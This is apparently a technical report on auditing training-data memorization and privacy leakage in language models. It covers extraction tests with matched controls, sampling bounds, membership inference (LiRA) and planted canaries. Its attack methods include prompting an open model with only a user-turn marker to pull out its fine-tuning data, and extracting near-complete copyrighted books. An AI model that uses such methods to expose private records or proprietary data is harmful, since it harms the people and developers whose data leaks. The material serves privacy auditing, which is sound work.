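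As a control for each book, the researchers used one that the same author published after the model's training cutoff. They set the threshold at the probability of the control's most predictable passage, rounded up to the next power of ten. They first removed old text from the controls, because a single well-known quotation could have pushed the threshold close to 1 and hidden nearly all memorization in the book under test. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen.

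| Book in the training data | Control | Threshold | Share of book above threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Effectively none | Not reported |

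The model gave the most predictable original passage in *The Secret of Secrets* a probability of roughly 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens, an average (geometric mean) of about 0.38 per token. A passage of *The Da Vinci Code* with a probability of one in a thousand is a billion billion times more likely. The model might eventually produce a passage from either book by luck, but it would need vastly more tries for the book it had not seen. This answers the argument that a model produces random text and will eventually type out any book.

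The census has no certified false-positive rate. Neighboring windows share most of their text, so they are not independent samples. The threshold also depends on the most predictable passage in a single control book, and another control might have given a different threshold. The shares in the last column of the table are reassuring on this point, because they remain large even when the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

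### Memorized but out of reach

The 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* that sampling could produce word for word within 100,000 tries per passage rises to 18.7% if up to five token edits are allowed, still far below the 68.5% above the threshold. Cooper and colleagues put the distinction between memorized and extractable text into a formal definition. A passage is extractably memorized only if it meets two conditions:

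1. Its score is above the threshold set by matched controls.
2. A fixed procedure can generate it within n queries with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the tester states both n and δ in advance.

In the example above, n is 100,000 and δ is 5%. A sentence that a chatbot repeats on request meets only the second condition, while a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ meets only the first.

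The second condition covers repeated sampling and other ways of generating text. A beam search on the book recovered some text that sampling would not reach within 100,000 tries: 1.8% of the book verbatim and 2.3% with small edits. A developer who considers only sampling will therefore slightly underestimate what a determined user could extract from an open-weight model.

### When the controls are imperfect

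The false-positive guarantee holds only if the controls were not in the training data and were drawn in the same way as the passages under test. Some mismatch is unavoidable. For example, Wikipedia entries from 2024 cover different events from those of 2022, and an author's style may change between books. If the controls would be harder to predict than the training passages even for a model that had seen neither, the threshold will be too low and the test will overestimate memorization.

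Some texts have no close match at all. Arthur Conan Doyle will not write another Sherlock Holmes story, so a tester would have to use other detective fiction and say so in the report. Morris and colleagues offer an alternative that compares two models on the same text. The number of bits a model has memorized about a passage is

log₂ P(target) − log₂ P(reference)

or zero if the result is negative. P(target) is the probability that the model under test gives the passage, and P(reference) is the probability from a second model that represents general knowledge of the language. If the two probabilities are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻⁶⁰, the model has memorized 50 bits. This avoids the search for matched text, but it works poorly if the reference model has memorized the passage too, as any large model probably has with Sherlock Holmes.

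Controls that contain training text make a test miss memorization, while controls that are too hard to predict make it report too much. Cooper and colleagues found older text in 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls. Removing those 12 raised the calibrated memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate, where a passage must beat every control. They describe this kind of contamination as making the test more conservative because it leads to fewer claims of memorization, which is true for a researcher trying to prove that a model memorized something. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, it is the more dangerous error, because a dozen bad controls could hide most of the memorization the test would otherwise find.

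A developer can reduce both problems by setting aside a random sample of documents from each source before training. These documents match the training data better than later ones because they come from the same period. The developer still needs to search the training data for near copies of them, since Liu and colleagues found that removing exact copies is not enough.

### Testing many passages at once

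The guarantee applies to each passage separately. If a developer tests 5,000 passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about five will pass the threshold by chance even if the model has memorized none. Limiting the chance of even one false report takes far more controls. With 5,000 controls, a developer could keep that chance below 5% for at most 250 passages. Keeping it below 0.1% for 5,000 passages would take about five million controls.

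The chosen false-positive rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. Any one set may give a threshold that is too low, which then applies to every passage in the test. For 5,000 controls and a chosen rate of 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues calculate that the true rate exceeds the chosen rate for 44% of possible sets but is at most 0.18% for 95% of them. A developer could report this 95% upper bound alongside the chosen rate.

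A passage that scores below the threshold may still be memorized, and a different score might detect it. In the Wikipedia experiment, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 0.74% of the 50-token training suffixes with greedy decoding, but when the researchers scored the suffixes by probability, 2.74% passed the threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate.

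## Which passages should be tested, and how many?

Developers usually test only a sample of the pre-training dataset, because running all of it through the model once takes about a third as much computation as the training did (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023, *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*). The choice of sample can determine the result.

### Two tests of VaultGemma

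In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion weights. Google trained it with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one training record can change the model. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) drew about a million passages uniformly from the training data and ran the standard 50-token test. VaultGemma reproduced none of the suffixes, even when the researchers allowed edits to 10% of the tokens. The same test had detected memorization in every Gemma model that Google trained without differential privacy.

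*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) tested VaultGemma on a much harder set of 14,460 passages from a benchmark based on the Pile. Each passage occurred at least five times in the Pile, had a prefix with only one continuation there, and had a suffix that neither repeated itself nor copied the prefix. With greedy decoding, VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of the suffixes exactly.

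| Model | Exact match | Up to 10% edits |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

Both results can be right, because Google estimated an average over all the training text, most of which no model memorizes, while Diwan and colleagues estimated a rate among passages they chose as the kind models tend to memorize. Google's privacy limit also applies to each 1,024-token sequence separately. A document could appear in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counted as a new sequence, so repeated text had weaker protection.

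However, the results are compatible only if Google's sample contained very few passages like the ones Diwan and colleagues used. If VaultGemma reproduces 7.6% of such passages, a sample with 40 of them would have a 4% chance of producing no exact copies. Diwan and colleagues assume that most of Google's sampled passages occurred once in the training data. Sinha and colleagues don't report how often the passages occurred, so outsiders can't check this assumption.

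Diwan and colleagues could not see Google's training data either, so some of their passages may never have been in it. If so, 7.6% is too low an estimate for the repeated passages that were in it. They also ran no matched controls, so some of the exact copies may be good guesses, which would make 7.6% too high. Guessing can't explain every copy, though, because VaultGemma correctly completed a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that looks random, when given the first half.

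### What a result of zero rules out

A test that finds nothing still leaves room for some memorization, and the sample size determines how much. Suppose the model has memorized a share p of all passages. The chance that n random passages include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If testing a million passages produces no hits, the upper bound on the memorization rate is about 3 per million. In a corpus of 100 billion passages, that bound still allows 300,000 memorized ones.

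| Random passages tested, with no hits | Upper bound on the rate | Memorized passages this allows in 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 billion |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300,000 |

VaultGemma's training data had 13 trillion tokens, or about 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so Google's result is consistent with up to about 390,000 memorized passages. This figure includes duplicates, so a memorized passage that appears 1,000 times adds 1,000 to the count. To lower the bound to 1,000 passages in 100 billion, a developer would have to test 300 million passages and find none memorized.

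A few hits don't change the arithmetic much. With one hit the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

The formula assumes that the tester draws each passage independently. Ten passages from one book give less information than ten from different books, because a model that has memorized one page of a book has often memorized others. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore take one passage from each of many documents. The bound applies only to the prompts and decoding method used in the test.

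### What an average hides

Google has used uniform samples for several generations of its models. For *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the Gemma Team (2025) drew a large sample across the training data and applied the same 50-token test, with the same 10% allowance for near-verbatim matches. The team charted the rates on a logarithmic scale without stating the numbers. The Gemma 3 models memorized much less than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. The 4-, 12- and 27-billion-weight versions had similar rates, and the 1-billion-weight version had a lower one. An automated scan found no personal information in the copied outputs.

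On average, the near-verbatim rate for Gemma 3 was about 24 times the exact rate. The same allowance multiplied the greedy rate by only 2.7 for OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, and by 1.7 for VaultGemma in the test by Diwan and colleagues. The Gemma Team doesn't explain the difference. It also gives no rate for unseen text, so some of the near matches may be guesses at formulaic passages. Still, a developer who published only the exact rate for Gemma 3 would have left out most of the matches the test found.

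Low averages can also hide works that a model has memorized almost completely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) first measured the usual average extraction rate. They used Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks and that several developers trained on. They drew three samples of 40,000 passages, each with ten passages from each of 4,000 books. They counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the exact suffix. The rates ranged from under 0.2% for Phi 4, whose developers left whole copyrighted books out of its training data, to about 0.6% for Llama 3.1 70B.

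An average of 0.6% could mean that the model memorized 0.6% of every book, or that it memorized six books in every thousand from cover to cover. To find out which was closer to the truth, the researchers tested 200 whole books on 14 models. They measured coverage, the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one extracted suffix. Llama 3.1 70B had coverage below 2% for most of the books and above 50% for 15 of them. The models in this table all trained on Books3:

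| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% | 36.4% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 88.8% | 71.8% | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| *The Hobbit* | 68.7% | 15.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 41.3% | 18.1% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

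The researchers picked half of the 200 books by hand, many of them because they were popular, and drew only the other half at random, so the 15 books do not give an estimate for Books3 as a whole. Low coverage does not prove that a book is safe. Coverage of *Beloved* by Llama 3.1 70B rose from 12.5% to nearly 80% when the researchers lengthened the prefix from 50 tokens to 800. Coverage of other books stayed near zero, and what the models reproduced from them was mostly copyright notices and famous quotations, which also appear in many other places.

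The tester also has to decide where in a document each passage should start. Cutting a document into consecutive blocks of 100 tokens takes little computation, but *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) points out that it can miss a memorized passage that crosses from one block into the next. Starting a new passage at every token avoids this but produces about 100 times as many passages. Cooper and colleagues compromised by starting a passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. Their experiments took 394 days of GPU time in total. A developer can use this method on a list of important works, but a whole corpus would require too much computation.

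### Sampling each kind of data separately

Stratified sampling avoids much of the trouble with averages. The tester sorts the training data into groups, samples each group separately, and reports a rate for each.

Suppose 0.01% of a corpus consists of distinctive passages with more than 100 copies, and the model reproduces 10% of them and nothing else. A uniform sample of a million passages would include about 100 from this group and produce about 10 hits, for a rate of 0.001%. A reader couldn't tell from this rate that one kind of text leaks 10% of the time. A sample of 3,000 passages from the group would produce about 300 hits and make the problem obvious. The tester can still calculate the overall rate by multiplying each group's rate by its share of the corpus and adding the results.

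The number of copies is the most important property to sort by. Its effect is hard to study in ordinary training data because the text that people copy most, such as software licenses, is often also easy to predict. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem with Hubble, a family of models they trained for research on memorization. They collected book passages, biographies, chats and test questions, removed matching documents from the training data, and randomly assigned each text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups must come from the number of copies or from chance. The texts with no copies serve as matched controls.

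The models had 1 billion or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with and without the insertions. The inserted text made up only 0.08% of the 100-billion-token dataset and did not noticeably affect the models' general abilities. The larger models needed fewer copies of a text to memorize it.

The number of copies at which memorization can be detected also depends on the measure. In the larger model trained on the smaller dataset, inserted Wikipedia passages had a significantly higher probability than the controls after 4 copies, but the model did not reproduce them significantly more often until there were 16. A developer who wants to know how many copies it takes to create a risk should therefore calculate probabilities for passages with few copies, as well as check whether the model reproduces them.

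Choosing passages by how many copies exist will catch an obscure manual that hundreds of websites have reposted, which a list of bestsellers would miss. Famous works did stand out in the study of whole books, but Hubble suggests that fame matters mainly because it produces copies. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into the training data the same number of times, the 1-billion-weight models memorized them about equally, and the 8-billion-weight models memorized the popular ones slightly more. These models are far smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, so fame may have a larger effect in larger models.

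That count should include reworded copies when the concern is facts about people. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact duplicates. When there were many copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better than the one trained on duplicates at supplying a person's details from the name alone. Software that looks only for identical text would have counted each paraphrase as unique.

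Sorting passages by source is useful because developers often have different obligations for different sources, such as licensed news archives, public code and customer records. Sampling each source separately also shows which one a problem comes from. If 3,000 passages from a licensed archive produce no hits, the developer can report a rate below 0.1% for that archive. A uniform sample of all the training data with no hits would not support that claim if only a handful of the sampled passages came from the archive.

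Sensitive records need a different approach, because a single leaked medical record can do serious harm even if the average leak rate is low. If a group of sensitive records is small enough, the developer should test all of them. This removes sampling error, although the model might still output a record in response to a prompt that the test didn't use.

The Hubble experiments showed that models retain text from late in training better than text from the start. A uniform sample gives both equal weight, but a developer who saved the order of the training data can sample more passages from the end.

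### Data from after pre-training

A sample of pre-training data contains nothing from the later stages of training. Developers put a lot of work into the datasets for those stages and often keep them secret. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an easy way to extract some of this data. Chat models learn during fine-tuning to expect special markers around each message. The researchers gave OLMo 2 13B only the marker that opens a user's turn and let the model continue. It generated a user's question and then an answer. They repeated this a million times.

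Researchers compared each of a model's outputs with the 939,000 examples in its fine-tuning data. Using a standard threshold of 0.90 for similarity by edit distance, they found almost no matches. They then used an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and found at least ten times as many matches by a conservative estimate. In one pair, the output had the same arithmetic problem and worked solution as the training example, but some of the multiple-choice options were different. The pair scored 0.986 for similarity of meaning, above the researchers' threshold of 0.95, but only 0.70 by edit distance.

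The tenfold figure depends on a broad definition of memorization that includes patterns and templates. The researchers didn't measure how often the outputs resembled comparable examples the model had never seen. A model that has learned to write arithmetic questions may produce something close to one of 939,000 examples by chance. A developer can check for this by holding back part of the fine-tuning data as a control.

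Models can memorize training questions word for word during reinforcement learning. Barbero and colleagues sampled 100,000 outputs from Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a model trained with rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems, and found exact training questions in some of them. The probability of some questions had risen from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during reinforcement learning, so at least some of the memorization happened at that stage. This is surprising because the training doesn't directly reward reproducing the question. Pappu and colleagues had found little sign of memorization from reinforcement learning in code models, but a developer can't assume that the same holds for other models and data.

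Outputs can be valuable to a competitor even if few are exact copies. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of the generated examples. The resulting model scored about as well on most of eight benchmarks as a version they trained on the original data, but it was clearly worse at following instructions. The attack works directly only on open-weight models, because a hosted product adds the markers itself and doesn't let users send them alone.

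Fine-tuning datasets are usually small enough to test in full, since running 939,000 examples through a model once takes little computation compared with pre-training. Barbero and colleagues found that models were more likely to reproduce examples when the pre-training data contained similar ones, so a developer who looks for copies only within the fine-tuning set will underestimate the risk.

### Predicting memorization before training ends

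All these tests take place after the developer has paid to train the model. It would be cheaper to predict which passages the model will memorize, and in 2023 Biderman and colleagues tested whether smaller models could be used to do this. They used the Pythia family, in which every model trained on the same data in the same order. They compared the passages each smaller model had memorized with those memorized by the largest, which has 12 billion weights. The test used 32-token prefixes and suffixes.

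They measured two things. Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorized passages that the 12-billion-weight model also memorized. Recall is the share of the large model's memorized passages that the smaller model had memorized too. The cost of training is roughly proportional to the number of weights when the amount of data stays the same, which gives the last column:

| Smaller model | Precision | Recall | Approximate cost relative to the 12B model |
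|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights | 95.6% | 19.7% | 0.6% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% | 3% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% | 12% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% | 58% |

Recall matters more than precision to a developer who wants to avoid leaks. The smallest model missed four-fifths of the passages that the large one memorized. Even a model trained with more than half as much compute as the large one missed a fifth. Biderman and colleagues advised against using small models to predict what a large one will memorize. They found that partly trained versions of the large model were also unreliable unless the developer had already used a sizable fraction of the full training compute.

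The high precision is still useful because if a trial model memorizes a customer's account number, the full model very probably will too, and the developer can remove the number before the full training run begins. If the trial model doesn't memorize the number, that is little evidence that the full model won't, so the developer should still include it in the final test.

Hubble offers a way to forecast memorization for groups of text instead of individual passages. A developer can insert artificial text into a trial run, vary the number of copies, and see how many it takes for memorization to begin. That number will change with the size of the model and the dataset, as it did between the Hubble models, so the developer needs trial runs of several sizes to judge whether it is rising or falling. Developers should not apply Hubble's thresholds to a model on the scale of the largest Gemma 3,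 which was trained on 14 trillion tokens, because the largest Hubble dataset had 500 billion.

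## Can a test show that one record was used in training?

Someone who already has a record can test whether a model was trained on it, even if the model doesn't reproduce any of it. In this test, called membership inference, they give the text to the model and check whether its tokens get higher probabilities than they would from a model not trained on it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried membership inference on commercial classification services, using data that included hospital discharge records.

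Membership in the training data can itself be sensitive. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical study, where knowing that someone took part can reveal that they have the disease. Similarly, if a clinic fine-tuned a model on letters to its HIV patients, an employer who found one of those letters could learn the patient's diagnosis by showing that the letter was in the training data, even if it mentioned only a changed appointment.

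Developers run the attack on their own model to measure how much an outsider could learn. They already know which records were in the training data, so they can check every guess. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes model owners attacking their own models before deployment as part of a data protection impact assessment, a formal analysis of the risks to the people whose data they use.

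### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on a record, which is the average of −log(probability) over the record's tokens. The loss is lower when the model assigns the tokens higher probabilities. The attacker picks a threshold and classifies every record with a loss below it as a member of the training set.

However, some text has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Xiong and colleagues list several attempts to correct for this without training other models. One divides the loss by the record's size after file compression, since simple text compresses well. Another, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities.

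The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, measures how predictable each record is by training other models, called reference models:

1. Draw many random halves of a large pool of records and train a reference model on each half. Any given record is then in the training data of about half the models.
2. Compute the record's loss under every reference model. This gives one set of losses from models that trained on the record (IN) and one from models that did not (OUT).
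3. Fit a probability distribution to each set.
4. Compute the record's loss s under the model being tested, and take the ratio p_IN(s) / p_OUT(s).
5. Call the record a member if the ratio exceeds a threshold, set so that only a chosen share of known non-members exceed it.

Suppose the losses for one letter average 2.8 under the IN models and 3.0 under the OUT models, and both sets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the tested model's loss is 2.75, the ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. A form letter with a loss of about 1.5 under every model has a ratio near 1, which is no evidence of membership. A simple loss threshold would have ranked the form letter as more likely to be a member because its loss is lower.

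### Why average accuracy is misleading

Accuracy can understate how much an attack reveals about individual people. For example, two attacks might each be tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Attack A is right 60% of the time about both groups, so it flags 600 members and 400 non-members. Since four in ten of the people it flags were never in the data, it gives little confidence about any one person. Attack B recognizes 10 members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, so it exposes those 10 people even though its accuracy is only 50.25%.

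Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members an attack correctly flags when it wrongly flags only, say, 1% or 0.1% of non-members. Random guessing flags the same share of both groups. Many studies also report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

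AUC can mislead in the same way as accuracy. On one image classifier, Jebreel and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.60 for a simple threshold and 0.56 for a lower-compute version of LiRA that uses only OUT models. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the threshold identified about 0.1% of members, no better than guessing, while this version of LiRA identified 3.3%.

### Attacks that detect the date

Several studies reported AUCs of around 0.8 for membership inference attacks on large language models, which try to tell whether a given record was used in training. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that such attacks often barely beat random guessing when the records used in training and those that weren't came from the same source.

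The most common reason for the gap is that the two groups come from different periods. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, took its members from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its non-members from articles written after the start of 2023, so an article that mentions events of 2023 must be a non-member. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classifier that only counted words, without using the language model. It identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false-positive rate, far more than the best published attack.

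Cleaning the data can introduce a similar flaw. If a tester removes every non-member that overlaps with the training data but leaves duplicates among the members, the groups no longer match. A word-counting classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on one benchmark prepared this way. The developer should remove duplicates from the whole collection before choosing the held-out records at random.

Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by using a Pythia checkpoint from late in the first pass through the training data. They treated text from just before the checkpoint as members and text from just after it as non-members. The two groups should be similar because Pythia's developers shuffled the data, and classifiers that saw only the text confirmed this by scoring between 0.49 and 0.51. Six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights then had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none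 significantly better than chance. But with only 1,000 records in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.52. It also left out LiRA because that attack needs too many reference models.

### Strong attacks on larger models

These failures could mean that language models leak little information about membership, or only that the attacks were weak. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, for *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. Their largest experiment used over 50 million text samples, compared with fewer than 100,000 in earlier work. Most attacks used 128 reference models.

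LiRA clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to their size. It was highest for the 85-million-weight model (0.699) and only 0.553 for the largest. When every model trained on the same amount of data, however, the larger ones were more vulnerable. For a 140-million-weight model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten, so the one-pass pre-training figures understate the risk to a small fine-tuning set that a developer goes over many times.

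The verdicts on individual records were unstable. The researchers trained a 302-million-weight model 127 times on the same data, changing only the random seed that set the data's order, and attacked each copy using the same reference models. The AUC hardly varied (0.752 ± 0.007). But at a 2% false-positive rate, the attack labeled about 18% of members "member" on roughly half the copies and "non-member" on the other half, a split statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. The same was true even of about 15% of the members correctly identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate. One likely cause is that models tend to retain less from records that come early in training.

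A correct guess that a person's record was used in training still exposes that person, even if the guess would change with a retrained model. But a developer who removes the flagged records and retrains may find that the new model exposes different ones. Jebreel and colleagues also found poor agreement between runs on image classifiers, though rankings of records varied less than yes-or-no verdicts.

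Outsiders face another difficulty because they must set the threshold using their own reference models. On a classifier trained with standard precautions against overfitting, an attack calibrated to a false-positive rate of 0.001% actually averaged 0.033%. If 1% of the candidates were members, about a third of those it flagged would be non-members. A developer who sets the threshold with the tested model's own scores will therefore overestimate how reliable the attack would be for an outsider.

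### One document or a dozen

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a cleaner experiment using a real developer's training recipe. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pre-training and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs. The documents in each pair matched in source, length and difficulty. The data and its order were otherwise the same as for the model that the Allen Institute for AI had released, so that model served as a control.

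In each of 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, one document was inserted into the training data once and its partner was held out. Training raised the probability of each token in the inserted document by about 2% on average, relative to the held-out partner, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. Yet comparing the two models' losses gave an AUC of 0.767 and identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If an outsider used this attack at that false-positive rate to screen 100,000 documents, 200 of them members, it would flag about 8 members and 998 non-members.

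Evidence adds up quickly over a collection. The last column below gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, at a 5% false-positive rate:

| Model used for comparison | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (best attack) | 0.566 | Not reported |
| Checkpoint from before the final stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same recipe and data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
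| Same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

The risk also depended on the kind of document. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 5.5% of scientific papers from arXiv. Repetition also raised the detection rate for arXiv papers, from 6% for those inserted once to 14% for two copies, 41% for four and 79% for eight. These rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. After all the later training that turned the model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

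### Can an outsider prove membership?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that membership inference cannot support an accusation against the developer of a large commercial model. An author who claims that a model was trained on their book must show that the model would rarely behave as it does if it had been trained without the book. The author can't show this because they can't train versions of the model without the book for comparison.

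The available substitutes all have problems. Texts from after the training cutoff differ in date. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but they help only with works published in that short period, and the developer may have collected data from that source years earlier. An author could compare the published book with unpublished drafts, but Zhang and colleagues challenge this with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and might have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novel would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about Harry Potter.

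Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect. After they inserted thousands of arXiv papers into the training data, the probability of each token in held-out papers rose by about 4%, and being in the training data added only about 2% more. An accuser without matched non-members could mistake the 4% rise for evidence of membership. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already found that attacks frequently flag non-members as members when they resemble one.

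Choosing the record at random solves the problem. Suppose an owner picks one of N meaningless strings at random and publishes it inside an article. If the model did not train on that string, the string has at most a k/N chance of being among the k most probable of the N strings under the model, by the same ranking argument used for matched controls. Planted test records rely on this principle. Zhang and colleagues also accept the extraction of a long passage as proof, because a model would almost never produce one by chance.

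Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) reply in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* that an auditor can do without randomization by correcting for the differences between the groups. The auditor estimates each record's propensity score, which is the probability that it is a member given only its content. If a book's vocabulary already makes membership 90% likely, a correct guess that it is a member is weak evidence that the model leaks. The method gave usable results on an image classifier and a small version of GPT-2, provided the groups overlapped enough. It is a reasonable way to audit a finished model if the propensity scores capture the differences that matter. However, it estimates how much the model leaks overall, so it does not show whether the model trained on a particular book.

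The word "cannot" is too strong for models with a public recipe and public data. An outsider can retrain the final stage of such a model, and the table shows that the resulting reference is nearly as good as the ideal one. Even so, the attack using it detected only 3.7% of single documents at a 1% false-positive rate. The objection applies to a developer who offers a failed attack as proof that a work was never in the training data, but not to one who holds out records at random and attacks the model to measure its leakage.

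### What a weak result tells the developer

A score near chance is little evidence against leakage if the attack was weak. On the same OLMo model and documents, an attack using the plain loss had an AUC of 0.519, while one using the comparison with the ideal reference had an AUC of 0.767. When Banaei and colleagues adjusted each document's score for its own statistical noise, the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 3.8% to 8.8%, with no new models or data. Even a strong attack therefore gives only a lower bound on leakage. Training dozens of reference models isn't feasible for a large pre-training run, but it may be for fine-tuning, where confidential records also usually enter.

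If a strong attack tested with randomly held-out controls identifies almost no training records at a low false-positive rate, the developer has good evidence that outsiders using similar methods would seldom identify a record of the kind tested. This evidence doesn't apply to records with more copies in the training data. It also doesn't apply to a patient with twenty letters in the data, because an outsider who has all of them can combine the evidence from each. The developer should therefore also score all of a person's records together and compare them with the records of people who were held out of training.

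A weak result also can't replace an extraction test. The six attacks that failed on Pythia were scored on typical passages, and models in that family still reproduce some of their training text word for word. Conversely, an attack can identify training records that are very unlikely to appear in the model's output. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 samples that LiRA ranked as the likeliest members for a 140-million-weight model, of which 713 were members, and ran the probabilistic extraction test on each. The highest probability of extraction was about 0.7%, and most were below 10⁻⁴³.

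## What do planted test records measure?

A developer can plant artificial records, called canaries, in the training data and then test whether the model leaks them. Each canary contains a random secret, such as a number, that a model could produce only by luck if it hadn't trained on that record. The developer also knows exactly how many copies of each canary the training data contains, and can hold out similar records as controls.

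Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They added one sentence containing a made-up social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number.

### Exposure

The probability that a model gives a canary is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on the model and on how ordinary the wording is. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare the planted secret with every other secret that could have filled the same place. They rank all the possible secrets by probability, with the most probable first, and calculate the canary's exposure:

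exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9:

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying secrets in the model's order. Half the time, a model that has learned nothing about the secret gives an exposure below 1. In one experiment, the model ranked the planted number, 281265017, first. The runner-up differed by one digit and was about 15 times less probable.

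A model may not readily output a secret even when it ranks that secret first. In that experiment, the most probable first digit was 0, but the planted number began with 2, so greedy decoding from the words alone would have missed it, though a more thorough search could still find it. Exposure values are comparable only when the number of possible secrets is the same. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) ranks each planted network identifier against 100 variants, so its maximum exposure is only 6.7 bits.

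Scoring a billion candidates takes a lot of computation, so a tester can score a random sample instead. If none of a million random alternatives is more probable than the canary, its exposure is above about 18 bits with 95% confidence. Carlini and colleagues estimate higher values by fitting a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolating.

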